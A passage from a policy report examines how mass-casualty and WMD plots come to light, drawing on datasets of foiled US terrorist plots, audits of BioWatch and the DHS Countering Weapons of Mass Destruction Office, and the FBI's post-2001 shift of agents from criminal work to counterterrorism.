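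Much of what outsiders know about the weapons programme comes from the cult's own members. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, examined how the group developed chemical and biological weapons. According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the research included extensive interviews with key members, some of them on death row. Researchers thus reconstructed the failed biological programme partly from the accounts of people who had had years to rethink them. The police could see little of the programme while it was running.

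The obvious reading is that Japan needed a mass-casualty track that could have combined what the four police forces knew and recognised what the residue in the soil meant. However, specialist chemists did recognise it months before the attack, and the police still took until March to organise a raid. Another reading is that better ordinary detective work might have prevented the attack without anyone thinking about chemical weapons. If Kanagawa police had solved the murder of the Sakamoto family in 1989, they would probably have arrested several senior members of the cult before it made any sarin. Both readings seem plausible, and a single case can't decide between them.

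### The Khan network

Specialists in the mass-casualty track had the first signals about Khan and kept them for a long time. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company, and took secret designs home to Pakistan. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the Dutch had been ready to arrest Khan in 1975 but that the CIA had asked them to let him go so it could watch him. From the late 1980s Khan and his partners sold nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

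Much of the trade looked lawful one order at a time. Companies in several countries made or shipped parts with plausible industrial uses, often through Dubai. A Malaysian engineering firm produced thousands of components and said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry, an explanation Malaysian police accepted in 2004. A customs officer, bank or local detective looking at any one of these transactions would have seen an invoice for machine parts and no complaint.

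In the Khan case, the people who knew what the centrifuge parts were for were different from those who could lawfully stop them. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, said in February 2004 that American and British intelligence had penetrated Khan's network over several years. They finally had a shipment stopped in October 2003. The German-owned ship *BBC China* was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and its owner agreed to divert it to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed the containers. Libya announced in December that it would give up its weapons programmes, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in early February 2004.

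Intelligence officers had good reasons to wait. An early arrest would have exposed their sources and left other suppliers in business, and a seizure made before they understood the wider network might only have led it to switch routes. But while they waited, Khan's customers kept receiving technology. An ordinary police force would rarely let such a serious crime continue for years, so the specialists' habit of waiting could be a disadvantage.

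Officials who described the operation also had an interest in calling it a success. Tenet was then defending his agency against criticism of its errors over Iraq's weapons. The comparison with Oregon and Japan is also limited, because Khan sold to governments, which buy on a scale and with a legal cover that a cult can't match. Still, people on a dedicated track detected a threat that everyday institutions had almost no chance of recognising. The case also formed the background to UN Resolution 1540, which requires domestic controls on such trade. The Security Council adopted it nearly three months after Khan's confession.

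### Who noticed first in American plots

Three famous cases can't show how plots typically come to light. To find out, Strom, Hollywood and colleagues (2010), in *Building on Clues*, collected all the terrorist plots against US targets from 1999 to 2009 that they could find in public sources such as court records, press reports and existing databases. They included plots outside war zones that were intended to cause casualties or catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. They left out hoaxes, cases that ended in acquittal and more than 135 attacks on property by animal-rights and environmental groups, none of which had been stopped beforehand.

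That left 86 plots, of which the authorities or the public foiled 68. The plotters carried out the other 18, a figure that includes failures at the last moment such as the bomb that did not explode on a flight to Detroit at Christmas 2009. For each foiled plot the researchers recorded who observed and reported the first clue. The final report that Strom and colleagues published in 2011 gives these results:

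| Source of the first clue | Foiled plots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law enforcement | 20 | 29% |
| Members of the public | 20 | 29% |
| State or local police | 15 | 22% |
| Intelligence | 13 | 19% |

Law enforcement and the public together supplied the first clue in 55 of the 68 plots, or 81%. People usually quote this figure from the study, but it is easy to read too much into it. The FBI does both criminal and intelligence work, so the researchers classified each clue by what the agents were doing at the time. A plot the bureau found through a foreign-intelligence wiretap counts as intelligence, while one it found in a criminal investigation counts as federal law enforcement. Some of those criminal investigations were presumably counterterrorism work by agents with no duties in everyday crime. Without the federal cases, state and local police and the public supplied the first clue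 in 35 plots, or 51%.

In 29 of the 68 cases, the clue was information about a specific plot, most often from a member of the public (12 cases) or from the plotter's attempt to recruit an undercover agent or informant (another 12). Reports of suspicious activity started 10 cases, and associations with known or suspected terrorists started about a quarter. In 12 cases, or 18%, the clue came from a police investigation of a crime with no apparent connection to terrorism. Half of these involved crimes that often pay for or prepare an attack, such as robbery or counterfeiting, and the rest involved matters like a traffic stop or a parole violation.

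So the share of plots that came to light purely through everyday policing is closer to one in five than four in five, which is still a lot given that the police were not looking for them. If the same share held for mass-casualty plots, strictly separating the tracks would put roughly one plot in five at risk of going unrecognised, although the officers who found these plots evidently did pass on what they knew.

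Ordinary crimes also gave investigators legal grounds to search. In 14 of the foiled plots, searches during a criminal investigation turned up evidence that justified a full terrorism inquiry, such as written attack plans, stockpiled weapons or bomb parts. The petrol station robberies in the Los Angeles plot that Mueller described to the Senate led to such a search. An officer who arrests a robber can often search a car or get a warrant for a home because of the robbery, whereas a judge would rarely grant a warrant on a faint suspicion of terrorism.

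Federal specialists pay little for much of this detection, because states, cities and counties pay most of the police officers involved. Strom and colleagues count more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States and recommend investing in their training and in public reporting. They also warn that ethnic or religious profiling could make the people most likely to hear of a plot lose trust in the police. About 40% of the plots failed because of tips from the public and informants.

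### Weak signals and precise tips

The cases in *Building on Clues* offer little support for the theory of pooled evidence, which holds that several weak signs, each nearly worthless alone, can together identify a plotter. Links to another investigation or to intelligence records triggered a full inquiry in only 3 of the 68 foiled plots. In 31 plots the first clue was enough, and in the other 34, investigators got what they needed by following up that clue with a search, surveillance or an interrogation.

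Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, reached a similar view from a study of unsuccessful attacks against the United States. He argues that agencies usually disrupt a plot when they obtain precise information about specific people and plans. This information tends to come from ground-level domestic work rather than from foreign espionage or a brilliant analyst who links scattered details.

This evidence weakens the case for large pooling systems, but perhaps less than it seems. Strom and colleagues warn that public sources probably understate what agencies achieve by linking databases, and they say their results are no argument against investing in it. Pooling also can't appear in the record of cases where nobody was in a position to do it. Weaver's speech and the four Japanese police forces are examples of linked signals that would have mattered if someone with authority had acted on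 them. Precise tips also depend on plotters who talk, so police are much less likely to learn of a plot by one careful person who tells nobody. In the American data, people acting alone carried out nearly 30% of their plots, against 16% for groups.

None of the 68 foiled plots first came to light through tripwire reports of people acquiring suspicious materials or stockpiling weapons, although investigators often found such stocks once they searched. The researchers could not explain this. Most of the plotters wanted guns and explosives. Many gun shop customers buy legally and in quantity, so an attempt to acquire a rare pathogen or a controlled chemical may well stand out more, but there were too few such cases to tell.

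In their second phase, the same researchers interviewed police, intelligence staff and people at fusion centres, offices where several agencies pool threat information. The interviewees described a tendency to pass reports up the chain on any suspicion at all. They had no uniform format or systematic way of reviewing reports, and they were frustrated that they rarely learned what became of the reports they sent. The economic model of divided effort predicts too few referrals, yet these officers seem to have referred almost everything. Perhaps this is because passing on a report takes little effort and shifts the blame to someone else if the suspect turns out to be dangerous. It also leaves the sorting to the receiving office, and officers who never hear the outcome can't learn to send better reports.

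The reporting rules fitted real plots poorly. The federal standard for suspicious activity reports focused on behaviour such as photographing unusual sites or testing security, but only one of the 68 foiled plots first came to light through a report of possible surveillance. The standard had no category for plots that police discovered while investigating unrelated crimes, and the researchers recommended adding one.

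### Where the clues got lost

Of the 18 plots that attackers carried out, seven had left clues that might have allowed someone to stop them. In three of these, the attackers were already under investigation or supervision, or had aroused suspicion. In the other four, somebody failed to follow up the clues or pass them on.

- Before the attacks of September 2001 the CIA knew that two of the hijackers had attended a terrorist meeting in Malaysia and had travelled to the United States, but did not tell the FBI or the aviation authorities in time.
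- The father of the Christmas 2009 bomber warned US diplomats about his son. Officials opened a file at the National Counterterrorism Center but did not put the name on the screening list, because the information was not specific enough.
- The FBI read messages between Nidal Hasan, an army officer, and a radical cleric, and decided that Hasan's research explained them. It didn't refer the matter to the army, and in November 2009 he opened fire at Fort Hood in Texas.
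- Police in Colorado drafted a request to search the home of one of the Columbine school attackers a year before the shootings, after a complaint that he was boasting online about bombs. Nobody carried out the search.

National security agencies already had three of these four clues, but the clues did not reach someone else who could act. Discussions of a dedicated track tend to focus on the opposite problem, in which a bank or local officer has a warning sign that never reaches the specialists. Four cases are far too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a new track would need a duty to send information out as well as a right to receive it. The Christmas case also shows a referral threshold set too high for the harm at stake, since a father's correct warning was not specific enough to meet it.

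### Newer counts and different answers

*Terrorist Plots Against the United States* (Strom, Hollywood and Pope, 2016) later extended the collection to 150 plots from 1995 to 2012 and concluded that the country was better at stopping plots after September 2001 than in the six years before.

*Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), a brief from START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, covers 121 plots between 1993 and 2017. The authorities or others wholly or partly foiled 82% of them. The main means of foiling a plot was government surveillance in 36% of cases, informants in 29%, tips from the community or family in 17%, and separate investigations in only 4%. These figures suggest that specialist work accounted for most of the foiled plots and that everyday policing contributed little.

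The two studies differ in which plots they included and what they recorded about them. START included only jihadist plots, which were the chief target of federal surveillance in those years, while white supremacist and anti-government plots make up 32 of the 86 in *Building on Clues*. START also recorded the main way each plot was stopped, whereas *Building on Clues* recorded the first clue. If a neighbour's warning led the FBI to plant an informant, *Building on Clues* would list the plot under the neighbour's warning, but START might list it under the informant.

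Stings make both counts harder to interpret. Of 61 plots that the authorities knew about from the time suspects first expressed their intent, 12 continued until the suspects tried to carry out the attack. In most of those 12, undercover officers had supplied inert weapons and waited for the suspect to use or collect them. START acknowledges the criticism that this can amount to entrapment. Some of these suspects might never have obtained a weapon without the officers' help. If so, the figures overstate both the number of dangerous plots and the agencies' success in stopping them.

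The largest of these datasets, from the US research institute RAND and its partners, holds 640 cases from 1995 to 2020, according to RAND's *About the Mass Attacks Defense Toolkit*. It covers attacks in public places that endangered at least four people, or were meant to, including school and workplace shootings. The US Justice Department's *Protecting Against Mass Attacks*, a summary of the same project, credits reports from the public with preventing almost two-thirds of the foiled plots. That is about twice the public's share in *Building on Clues*, probably because of the school and workplace cases, in which classmates and colleagues often hear the would-be attacker make threats.

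RAND also set out to include false positives, meaning serious investigations or arrests of people who turned out not to be planning an attack. Few studies of this kind include them, though they are needed to estimate how many innocent people a given warning sign would wrongly flag. RAND deliberately included extra cases from 2016 to 2020 and did not manage to collect every school plot, so it warns against using the sample to measure trends.

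### Plots with unconventional weapons

All of these counts consist mostly of bombings and shootings. Only 7 of the 86 plots in *Building on Clues* involved CBRN weapons. White supremacist groups planned three of them, and two more had unknown or non-ideological motives, including the anthrax letters of 2001. The report doesn't break down the first clues for these seven, and a breakdown of so few cases would mean little. A bomb plot requires ingredients that many people would recognise as dangerous, and often accomplices, but the Oregon poisoners bought what they needed openly, and only a few members of the commune knew about the plot.

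The best-known count of incidents involving one kind of mass-casualty material is the Incident and Trafficking Database of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which records nuclear and other radioactive material that has escaped regulatory control. States reported 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material*. The agency considers 359 of them, nearly 8% or about 11 a year, to be connected with trafficking or malicious use. Another 68% were probably unconnected. Nobody could determine the intent behind the remaining 24%, about 1,100 incidents, which is three times the number connected with trafficking or malicious use.

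The database includes thefts, illegal possession, attempted sales, smuggling, unauthorised disposal and the discovery of lost radiation sources. More than half of the 730 recorded thefts and attempted thefts happened during authorised transport, and in the past decade the share was nearly 70% (Nuclear News, *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport*, 2026). The first official to hear of such a theft may well be a local police officer with a report of a missing vehicle or package, and in that case whether the officer knows whom to call matters more than the skills of any specialist unit.

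These totals group incidents by what happened to the material and why. They don't show how many seizures began with an informant, a radiation alarm at a border or an owner's stock check, so we can't tell from them which track detects cases first. They also depend on what governments choose to report. In a release on an earlier year's figures, the IAEA said that only 32 of the 145 participating states had reported an incident. The others may have had no incidents, or may have failed to find or declare them. A country that buys better detectors would probably report more incidents even if smuggling stayed the same.

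### What leaves no record

Published counts probably understate how many plots intelligence services discover, because the services rarely publicise the plots they stop, which could reveal their methods. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, notes in a policy brief that intelligence successes get less publicity than failures and that several well-known databases omit foiled attacks altogether. Police and the public supplied the first clue in 55 of the 68 foiled plots in *Building on Clues*. For their share to fall to half, intelligence services would have had to discover another 42 plots that never became public, more than three times the 13 credited to them. That seems unlikely for ordinary bomb plots, which usually end in a trial, but less unlikely for plots that intelligence services broke up abroad.

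A failed plot can also go unnoticed. The anthrax attempt in Tokyo would have been known only as a complaint about a smell if the cult's later attack had not led police to its members. The Oregon poisonings might still be attributed to poor kitchen hygiene if nobody had confessed. Both groups were discovered partly because they were large, quarrelsome and involved in other crimes. A small group with no other offences could have escaped notice. Lists of known cases therefore tend to exaggerate how often everyday crime exposes a mass-casualty plot.

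The same lists do not measure deterrence. Much of the mass-casualty track's work, such as refusing licences, locking up materials and making sellers wary, happens before there is a plot to count. Someone who gives up after being refused a dangerous substance will not appear in Strom's 86 cases or START's 121, and nobody knows how many such people there are. Records of refused sales and licences, with some follow-up of what the would-be buyers did next, would be a start towards an estimate, but most belong to companies and licensing offices that have no reason to publish them.

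## Audits and budgets of dedicated weapons-of-mass-destruction offices

A bank that stops a fraudulent payment is often saving its own money. US federal law limits a customer's loss on a stolen debit card to $50 if the customer reports the theft within two business days, and the bank covers the rest. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers tricked into sending money to fraudsters, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. Online platforms bear less of the loss directly, but fraud makes them pay refunds and lose advertisers and users. These companies therefore have a reason to fund fraud teams every year, whatever Congress does.

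No company has a comparable stake in preventing a mass-casualty attack. Prevention is what economists call a public good, because it benefits everyone who might have been a victim, whether or not they paid for it. A gene-synthesis company, which makes DNA to order, pays the full cost of checking a suspicious customer but would bear only a small part of the damage from an epidemic.

Most of the mass-casualty track's money therefore comes from annual appropriations, and some of its legal powers come from statutes that expire. Both can lapse for reasons unrelated to the threat. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119–86* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security's budget for the fiscal year that began in October 2025, became law on 30 April 2026, seven months into that year.

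### From a seller's suspicion to an FBI case

The tripwire part of the track costs the government little because sellers watch for suspicious orders. A gene-synthesis company compares each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. If something looks wrong, it asks what the DNA is for. Since 2010, federal guidance has advised companies that still have doubts to contact the WMD coordinator at the nearest FBI field office. A chemical seller can do the same, or call the local police or the FBI's public tip line.

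The coordinator checks the bureau's records for the customer and, if the report seems serious, consults the WMD Directorate at headquarters. Specialists there and in other agencies judge whether the materials could make a working weapon and whether the customer seems to mean harm. The coordinator may close the matter after a phone call or a visit, or open an investigation with the local Joint Terrorism Task Force.

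In February 2011 a chemical supplier told the FBI about an order for phenol, which can be used to make an explosive, from Khalid Aldawsari, a Saudi student in Texas. He wanted it delivered to a freight company, whose staff also became suspicious and called the police. Agents found that he had already bought the two acids he needed, apparently without anyone reporting him. They arrested him about three weeks after the supplier's report. In 2012 a court sentenced him to life in prison for attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction, which here meant a conventional bomb.

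None of the foiled plots that Strom and colleagues counted up to 2009 began with a report like this, so the case is useful evidence that tripwires can work. It also shows their limits, because two of the three purchases raised no alarm. Outsiders can't tell which result is more typical because the FBI doesn't regularly publish how many tripwire reports it receives, how many lead to investigations or how many involve harmless customers.

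A 2009 audit by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General examined the coordinators who receive these reports. Auditors interviewed officials at headquarters and in field offices and reviewed staffing, training and case records. They found that every field division had a coordinator, but coordinators often could not name the most serious WMD threats and weak points in their area. The intelligence analysts who should have helped them frequently worked apart from them. The bureau had set no minimum qualifications for the post and could not reliably show who had completed the training.

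These are serious faults in a system that relies on local knowledge, since a seller who has never had a visit may not know whom to call. But the auditors checked whether the FBI was ready to receive warnings, not how many dangerous buyers it caught or missed. The audit is also 17 years old and covered a directorate that had existed for only three years.

### BioWatch

Auditors had something more concrete to examine in BioWatch, a network of air samplers that the Department of Homeland Security started in 2003. Samplers in more than 30 metropolitan areas drew air through filters. Workers collected the filters, usually once a day, and laboratories tested them for the DNA of a few disease organisms. A warning could come as late as 36 hours after a release, but doctors might still have time to give antibiotics before most victims fell ill. The network cost about $80 million a year.

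The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported on the BioWatch network in 2015. Department officials told GAO that BioWatch could detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties. After reviewing the department's tests and computer models, GAO concluded that the department had no reliable basis for knowing what the system could detect. The department had commissioned four major tests, but it had never set technical performance requirements, so it had no standard to judge the results against. The tests also did not fully reproduce the conditions that samplers face in a city.

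By then, laboratories had reported more than a hundred positive results, none of them from an attack. Some organisms on the list also live in soil and wild animals, so a correct laboratory result can still be a false alarm. This is another example of the base-rate problem. Each alarm could lead city officials to consider closing a transport system or handing out drugs.

The department planned to replace the network with automatic detectors that would analyse the air on the spot, at an estimated lifetime cost of $5.8 billion, but cancelled them in 2014. It then began work on another replacement, and GAO warned in 2021 that this technology might also produce too many false alarms. That same year, the department's inspector general found that BioWatch routinely tested for only 6 of 14 biological agents known to be threats. The department was still searching for a replacement in September 2026,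 when Graham (2026) reported in *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say* that new technologies were forcing it to rethink how it detects biological agents.

BioWatch had its own budget and a single purpose, but neither gave its managers a way to find out whether it worked. They had no real attacks to check it against, so they depended on artificial tests. They could have decided in advance what a good result would be, but they did not.

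### The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office

In December 2017 Homeland Security Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen merged most of the office that ran BioWatch with the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office to form the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction (CWMD) Office. The department's leaders had wanted such a merger for several years, to give these threats more prominence and reduce duplication. GAO reviewed an earlier version of the plan in 2016 and found that the department had not properly documented its comparison of the costs and benefits. In December 2018 Congress authorized the new office in law, but only for five years.

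Besides BioWatch, the office inherited problems from the nuclear detection office, which had spent years developing new radiation portals, the large scanners that lorries drive through at border crossings. GAO found in 2007 that the detection office had let manufacturers do trial runs with almost all of the test materials and adjust their machines before the formal tests. The department abandoned the new portals in 2011. Another programme, Securing the Cities, helps large cities detect nuclear and radiological material. GAO found in 2019 that the department did not collect enough information to track how cities spent the programme's money or how well they performed.

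The office also ranked at or near the bottom for morale in government-wide surveys during its early years. David Willman reported in the *Los Angeles Times* in July 2019 that more than 100 scientists and policy specialists had left or moved to other work, and that the office had cut back training and exercises. Mergers often unsettle staff, so low morale does not prove that a dedicated office was a bad idea. But losing specialists is especially harmful to an office justified mainly by its specialist knowledge.

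The five-year authorisation ran out in December 2023, and Congress never agreed on a long-term renewal. It still funded the office at roughly $400 million a year, which kept the staff in place but gave them little assurance about the future.

Congress also controlled whether the department could break the office up. Every year since fiscal 2007, the department's budget law has barred it from using its general power to reorganise itself without explicit permission. Painter (2026), in *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations*, a Congressional Research Service report, describes how Congress relaxed that ban for the CWMD Office. In fiscal 2022 Congress made an exception for moving certain functions out of the office. The Trump administration's fiscal 2026 budget request proposed eliminating the office, and the House Appropriations Committee agreed. The final law extended the exception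 to all of the office's functions.

Section 513 of the law lets the department move the functions of the office's Assistant Secretary, and "any other functions" of the office, to other parts of the department. The moves must be consistent with a table in the bill's explanatory statement. Congress thus ended the office by lifting a ban on reorganisation in a spending law. Patrick Coyle, who writes a blog on chemical-facility security, later argued that Congress still needed to rewrite the office's founding statute to match.

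### Where the work and the money went

Coyle (2026) reports in *DHS CWMD Office to Close* that the training group went to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), and the radiation portals and their staff went to Customs and Border Protection. A civil service coordinator replaced the Assistant Secretary. Coyle thinks both transfers make sense, since border officers work where the portals stand and FEMA already runs much of the department's training. He also expects the coordinator's lower rank to reduce the influence of WMD work within the department. His account began with a LinkedIn post by the office's training manager, but official documents support at least the part about FEMA.

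The Senate Appropriations Committee's explanatory statement, *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, tells FEMA to propose how it will divide the money for overseeing the programmes it received from the WMD office, and invites it to recommend "efficiencies or reductions". The same document provides $26.4 billion for disaster relief. WMD training now belongs to an agency that deals with floods and hurricanes every year, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that its managers will pay more attention to those disasters than to WMD training. The committee also complained that FEMA had held back preparedness grants until the last week of fiscal 2025, and that states still could not get the money nearly four months later.

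The office's own accounts emptied. OMB (2026), the White House budget office, approved a schedule on 23 June with zero on every line of the WMD office's new account for assistance to states and cities, including Securing the Cities, training and biological support. This doesn't prove the programmes ended, because Congress could have put the money in the accounts of the agencies that took them over.

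A second schedule from OMB (2026), approved on 30 August, covers operating money left over from the previous year. It allots the final quarter only $291,120 of the roughly $26 million available for fiscal 2026. It also records a plan to transfer another $8.164 million to the Secret Service to cover budget shortfalls for major security events, celebrations of the country's 250th anniversary and armoured vehicles.

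The notice for the Secret Service transfer cites section 503, a general power to move up to 5% of an appropriation after 30 days' notice to Congress, whereas section 513 lets the Secretary move the office's old funds only as needed for the reorganisation. The transfer therefore did not depend on the permission to break up the office. The planned sum is exactly 5% of the $163.28 million that Congress had provided for the office's operations. It is small for a department of this size, but Congress had appropriated the money to prevent rare attacks, and the department planned to spend it on events with fixed dates and an obvious need for guards.

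### Chemical security without legal powers

Chemical security failed differently, because the staff remained but their legal powers expired. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which began in 2007, required any site with more than a set quantity of certain dangerous chemicals to report them to the Department of Homeland Security. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which later ran the programme, classed about 3,200 sites as high-risk. Those sites had to follow a security plan, admit inspectors and submit the names of people with access so the government could check them against its terrorist watch list.

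In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme. Senator Rand Paul objected to passing the extension without a full Senate vote, and the authority expired on 28 July. CISA could no longer require plans, carry out compulsory inspections or run the watch-list checks, and had to rely on companies that volunteered.

CISA said more than a third of its inspections had found at least one gap in a site's security. This is better evidence than a count of visits because it suggests inspectors found faults that owners had missed or left unfixed. It doesn't show how often anyone would have used those gaps to steal chemicals. A company may keep up its fences for its own reasons, but it can't search the government's watch list itself, so even the most careful sites lost some protection.

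### White House biosecurity staff

A White House team coordinates other agencies and has no border posts or laboratories of its own, so cutting its staff removes most of what it does. By the end of Joe Biden's presidency, as many as 30 people there worked on biosecurity, according to three former officials cited in *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), a *Washington Post* story carried by *The Philadelphia Inquirer*. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the team shrank until at times nobody in the White House worked solely on biosecurity, according to *The Jerusalem Post*'s account of the same story.

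Think Global Health reported that everyone in the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy had left by the end of June 2025, even though the law required the White House to maintain the office. Gerald Parker, who led biosecurity work at the National Security Council, resigned in July.

The administration began rebuilding about a year later. In early July 2026 it appointed Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration official, to lead the pandemic office, and Rachel Idowu returned to the National Security Council as director of bioresponse, according to NOTUS, a Washington news site. The Inquirer's August story linked the rebuilding to officials' growing fear that AI could make deadly pathogens easier to create. A former White House expert told the paper that the administration had "kneecapped themselves in their ability to create any policy that would have staying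 power".

In *How Donald Trump Can Fix US Biodefense*, Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, accuses the previous administration of underfunding and mismanaging preparedness. He credits Trump with ordering the National Security Council to strengthen biosecurity on his first day back in office and with quickly nominating an experienced official, Bob Kadlec, to a key post. These were real decisions, but the order will achieve little if the council then loses the staff needed to carry it out.

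The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* argues that a separate pandemic office had divided pandemic preparedness from other biodefence work, and that the staff cuts then left too few officials to deal with biological events. A merger might have solved the first problem, but only with enough staff.

### Political weakness or poor performance

Dedicated offices may be politically fragile because the public they protect rarely notices them and a quiet year makes them look unnecessary. The explanatory statement for fiscal 2026 offers some support for this reading. It set out how to divide up the CWMD Office, but it directed FEMA to maintain its staffing and not to carry out any plan for its own elimination or reorganisation without an act of Congress. It also provided $35.8 million to restore positions that FEMA had lost in 2025. States and cities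 depend on FEMA's money after every disaster, so it has many more defenders in Congress.

The other reading is that the CWMD Office did poor work and that its functions belong with the agencies that use them. GAO's findings on BioWatch and Securing the Cities fit this reading, as does the record on morale. Moving the portals to the border agency should also mean that the people who buy the equipment hear from those who operate it. But BioWatch and the failed portals predate the office, and transferring unreliable detectors to another agency will not make them reliable. GAO also did not compare the office with an alternative, so its reports can show that a programme had faults but not that another agency would have run it better.

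The absence of attacks can't settle the question either. If each attack causes a loss of $10 billion, the invented figure used earlier, an office costing $400 million a year pays for itself by preventing one attack every 25 years. This office lasted a little over eight years. If attacks would happen at that rate without it, there would be about a 72% chance of no attack in eight years even if the office were useless.

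A workshop report from CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, finds no good explanation for the near absence of biological attacks, since the technical barriers seem low and deterrence seems weak. The report suggests that other weapons may look more promising to attackers, or that the taboo against using disease is stronger than often assumed. If either is true, dedicated offices have done less to prevent attacks than their supporters would claim, and closing one would not cause a visible rise in attacks.

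Some specialist units inside larger agencies, such as the Nuclear Emergency Support Team and the FBI's coordinators, have lasted much longer. That suggests placing a small dedicated unit inside a large organisation, with a protected budget, rather than setting it up alone. Being part of a large agency doesn't guarantee that a programme will keep its powers, however, as the chemical-security programme was part of one and still lost its powers on an expiry date set by law.

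For the CWMD Office, the two readings are hard to separate, since poor results leave an office with few defenders, and an uncertain future drives away people who could improve it. Poor performance is a less convincing explanation for what happened at the White House. The administration was hiring biosecurity officials again about a year after the last ones left, which suggests it still thought the work was worth doing.

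## Organisations that carried both missions

The CWMD Office's work went to agencies that already had other duties, and the specialist units that have lasted longest also belong to larger organisations. One risk of combining work on frequent and rare threats is that one will take staff from the other. The FBI, Britain's MI5, the US Secret Service and the world's banks have all handled both. Their histories are rough natural experiments at best, since other things were usually changing at the same time.

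### The FBI after September 2001

In May 2002 the FBI made counterterrorism and counterintelligence its top two priorities. Its director formally moved more than 500 agents out of traditional criminal work, which covers drugs, organised crime, violent crime, white-collar crime and civil rights. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, in *The External Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization Efforts* (2005), compared that work in fiscal year 2000 with that in fiscal year 2004.

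| | 2000 | 2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents working on traditional crime | 6,664 | 4,474 | −33% |
| Criminal investigations opened | 62,782 | 34,451 | −45% |
| Criminal matters referred to federal prosecutors | 22,876 | 16,725 | −27% |

The FBI had planned to move 1,143 posts out of criminal work, but the number of agents actually doing that work fell by 2,190. Officials told the auditors that field offices had diverted more agents as needs arose because they had orders to leave no terrorism-related matter unaddressed. According to The Washington Times (2004), the bureau had also exceeded its plan a year earlier, using 3,656 agents on terrorism when it had planned to use 2,811 in fiscal 2003.

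In the cost formula for alarms, that order set the threshold at zero. Even a catastrophic threat doesn't justify following up every lead, however weak. With no threshold, the number of agents assigned to terrorism depended on the number of leads, and the planned figure for criminal work became little more than a forecast.

The FBI seems to have cut back most on small cases. Each agent on criminal work opened about 9.4 cases in 2000 and 7.7 in 2004, but referrals to prosecutors rose slightly, from 3.4 to 3.7 per agent. This is consistent with the bureau dropping minor cases and keeping those likely to reach court, although some of the 2004 referrals must have come from cases opened in earlier years. For fraud against banks and other financial institutions, the FBI cut the number of agents on cases under $100,000 from 111 to 20.

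The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General concluded that no other agency filled that gap or the one in telemarketing and wire fraud. The Drug Enforcement Administration and the federal firearms agency partly filled the gap in drug cases by sending more of them to prosecutors. Local police often lacked the expertise or jurisdiction for complicated financial crime.

Yet when the auditors surveyed 3,514 state and local agencies, of which about 36% replied, few respondents said that the FBI's shift had impaired their work. For most kinds of traditional crime only 5 to 6% said so, and for white-collar crime 9% did. Police officials described more serious problems in follow-up interviews, but the auditors had chosen some of their departments because they had reported an effect, good or bad. The survey results may also have been mild because a fraud that nobody investigates adds nothing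 to a local detective's workload. The victim bears the loss, and the auditors didn't survey victims.

Some of the decline had other causes. The FBI adopted its policy of leaving most non-violent bank robberies to others in March 2001, six months before the attacks. It also opened 11,617 fewer violent-fugitive cases in 2003 than in 2000, according to UPI's *Anti-terror diverts FBI from other crimes* (2004), a drop equal to about 40% of the total fall in criminal cases by 2004. The US Marshals Service was already hunting fugitives too, so the public probably lost less from that cut than from the cut in bank fraud work.

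These audits cover only the downsides of the shift. The auditors didn't estimate how many attacks the extra agents prevented, and their "terrorism-related" category also included counterintelligence and computer intrusions. If the transferred agents stopped even one attack on the scale of September 2001, most people would think that justified the lost fraud cases. The staffing figures don't show whether that happened.

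More than five years after the September 11 attacks, the Justice Department had still not replaced at least 2,400 agents moved to counterterrorism, according to the newspaper investigation in AviationPros' *FBI's Focus on Fighting Terrorism*. Charles Mandigo, a former head of the FBI's Seattle office, said politicians had accepted the trade-off, but he wondered whether the public knew about it.

Earmarked money gave one kind of everyday crime some protection. In 2004 a separate fund paid for 420 agents to work on health-care fraud, and the FBI used about 380 (90%) of them for that work, compared with 78% of the agents it had planned for traditional crime as a whole. The FBI said the fund also covered costs other than agents' salaries. Even so, the people who controlled the fund could see the shortfall and ask about it, while a bank whose fraud case was not investigated could not.

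In 2025 the Trump administration assigned many FBI agents to immigration enforcement. According to figures Senator Mark Warner released that October, nearly a quarter of all agents were doing this work, with a higher share in the largest field offices. Some came from counterterrorism, and the bureau reportedly moved a number of them back after the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. An agency with both missions can therefore lose staff for rare threats to more frequent work if that work has strong enough political backing.

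### MI5 and serious crime

MI5, Britain's domestic security service, moved in the opposite direction in the 1990s. It had mainly worked against espionage and Irish terrorism, and both threats seemed to be shrinking. Statewatch, a civil-liberties monitoring group, argued in *Turf war* that MI5 took the IRA ceasefire of August 1994 as its signal to seek a role in policing.

An amendment to the *Security Service Act 1989*, in force from 14 October 1996, gave MI5 the added function of supporting the police and other law enforcement agencies in preventing and detecting serious crime. The idea had been attractive because MI5 had spare capacity, but that capacity was less certain by then because the IRA had ended its ceasefire with a bomb in London's Docklands.

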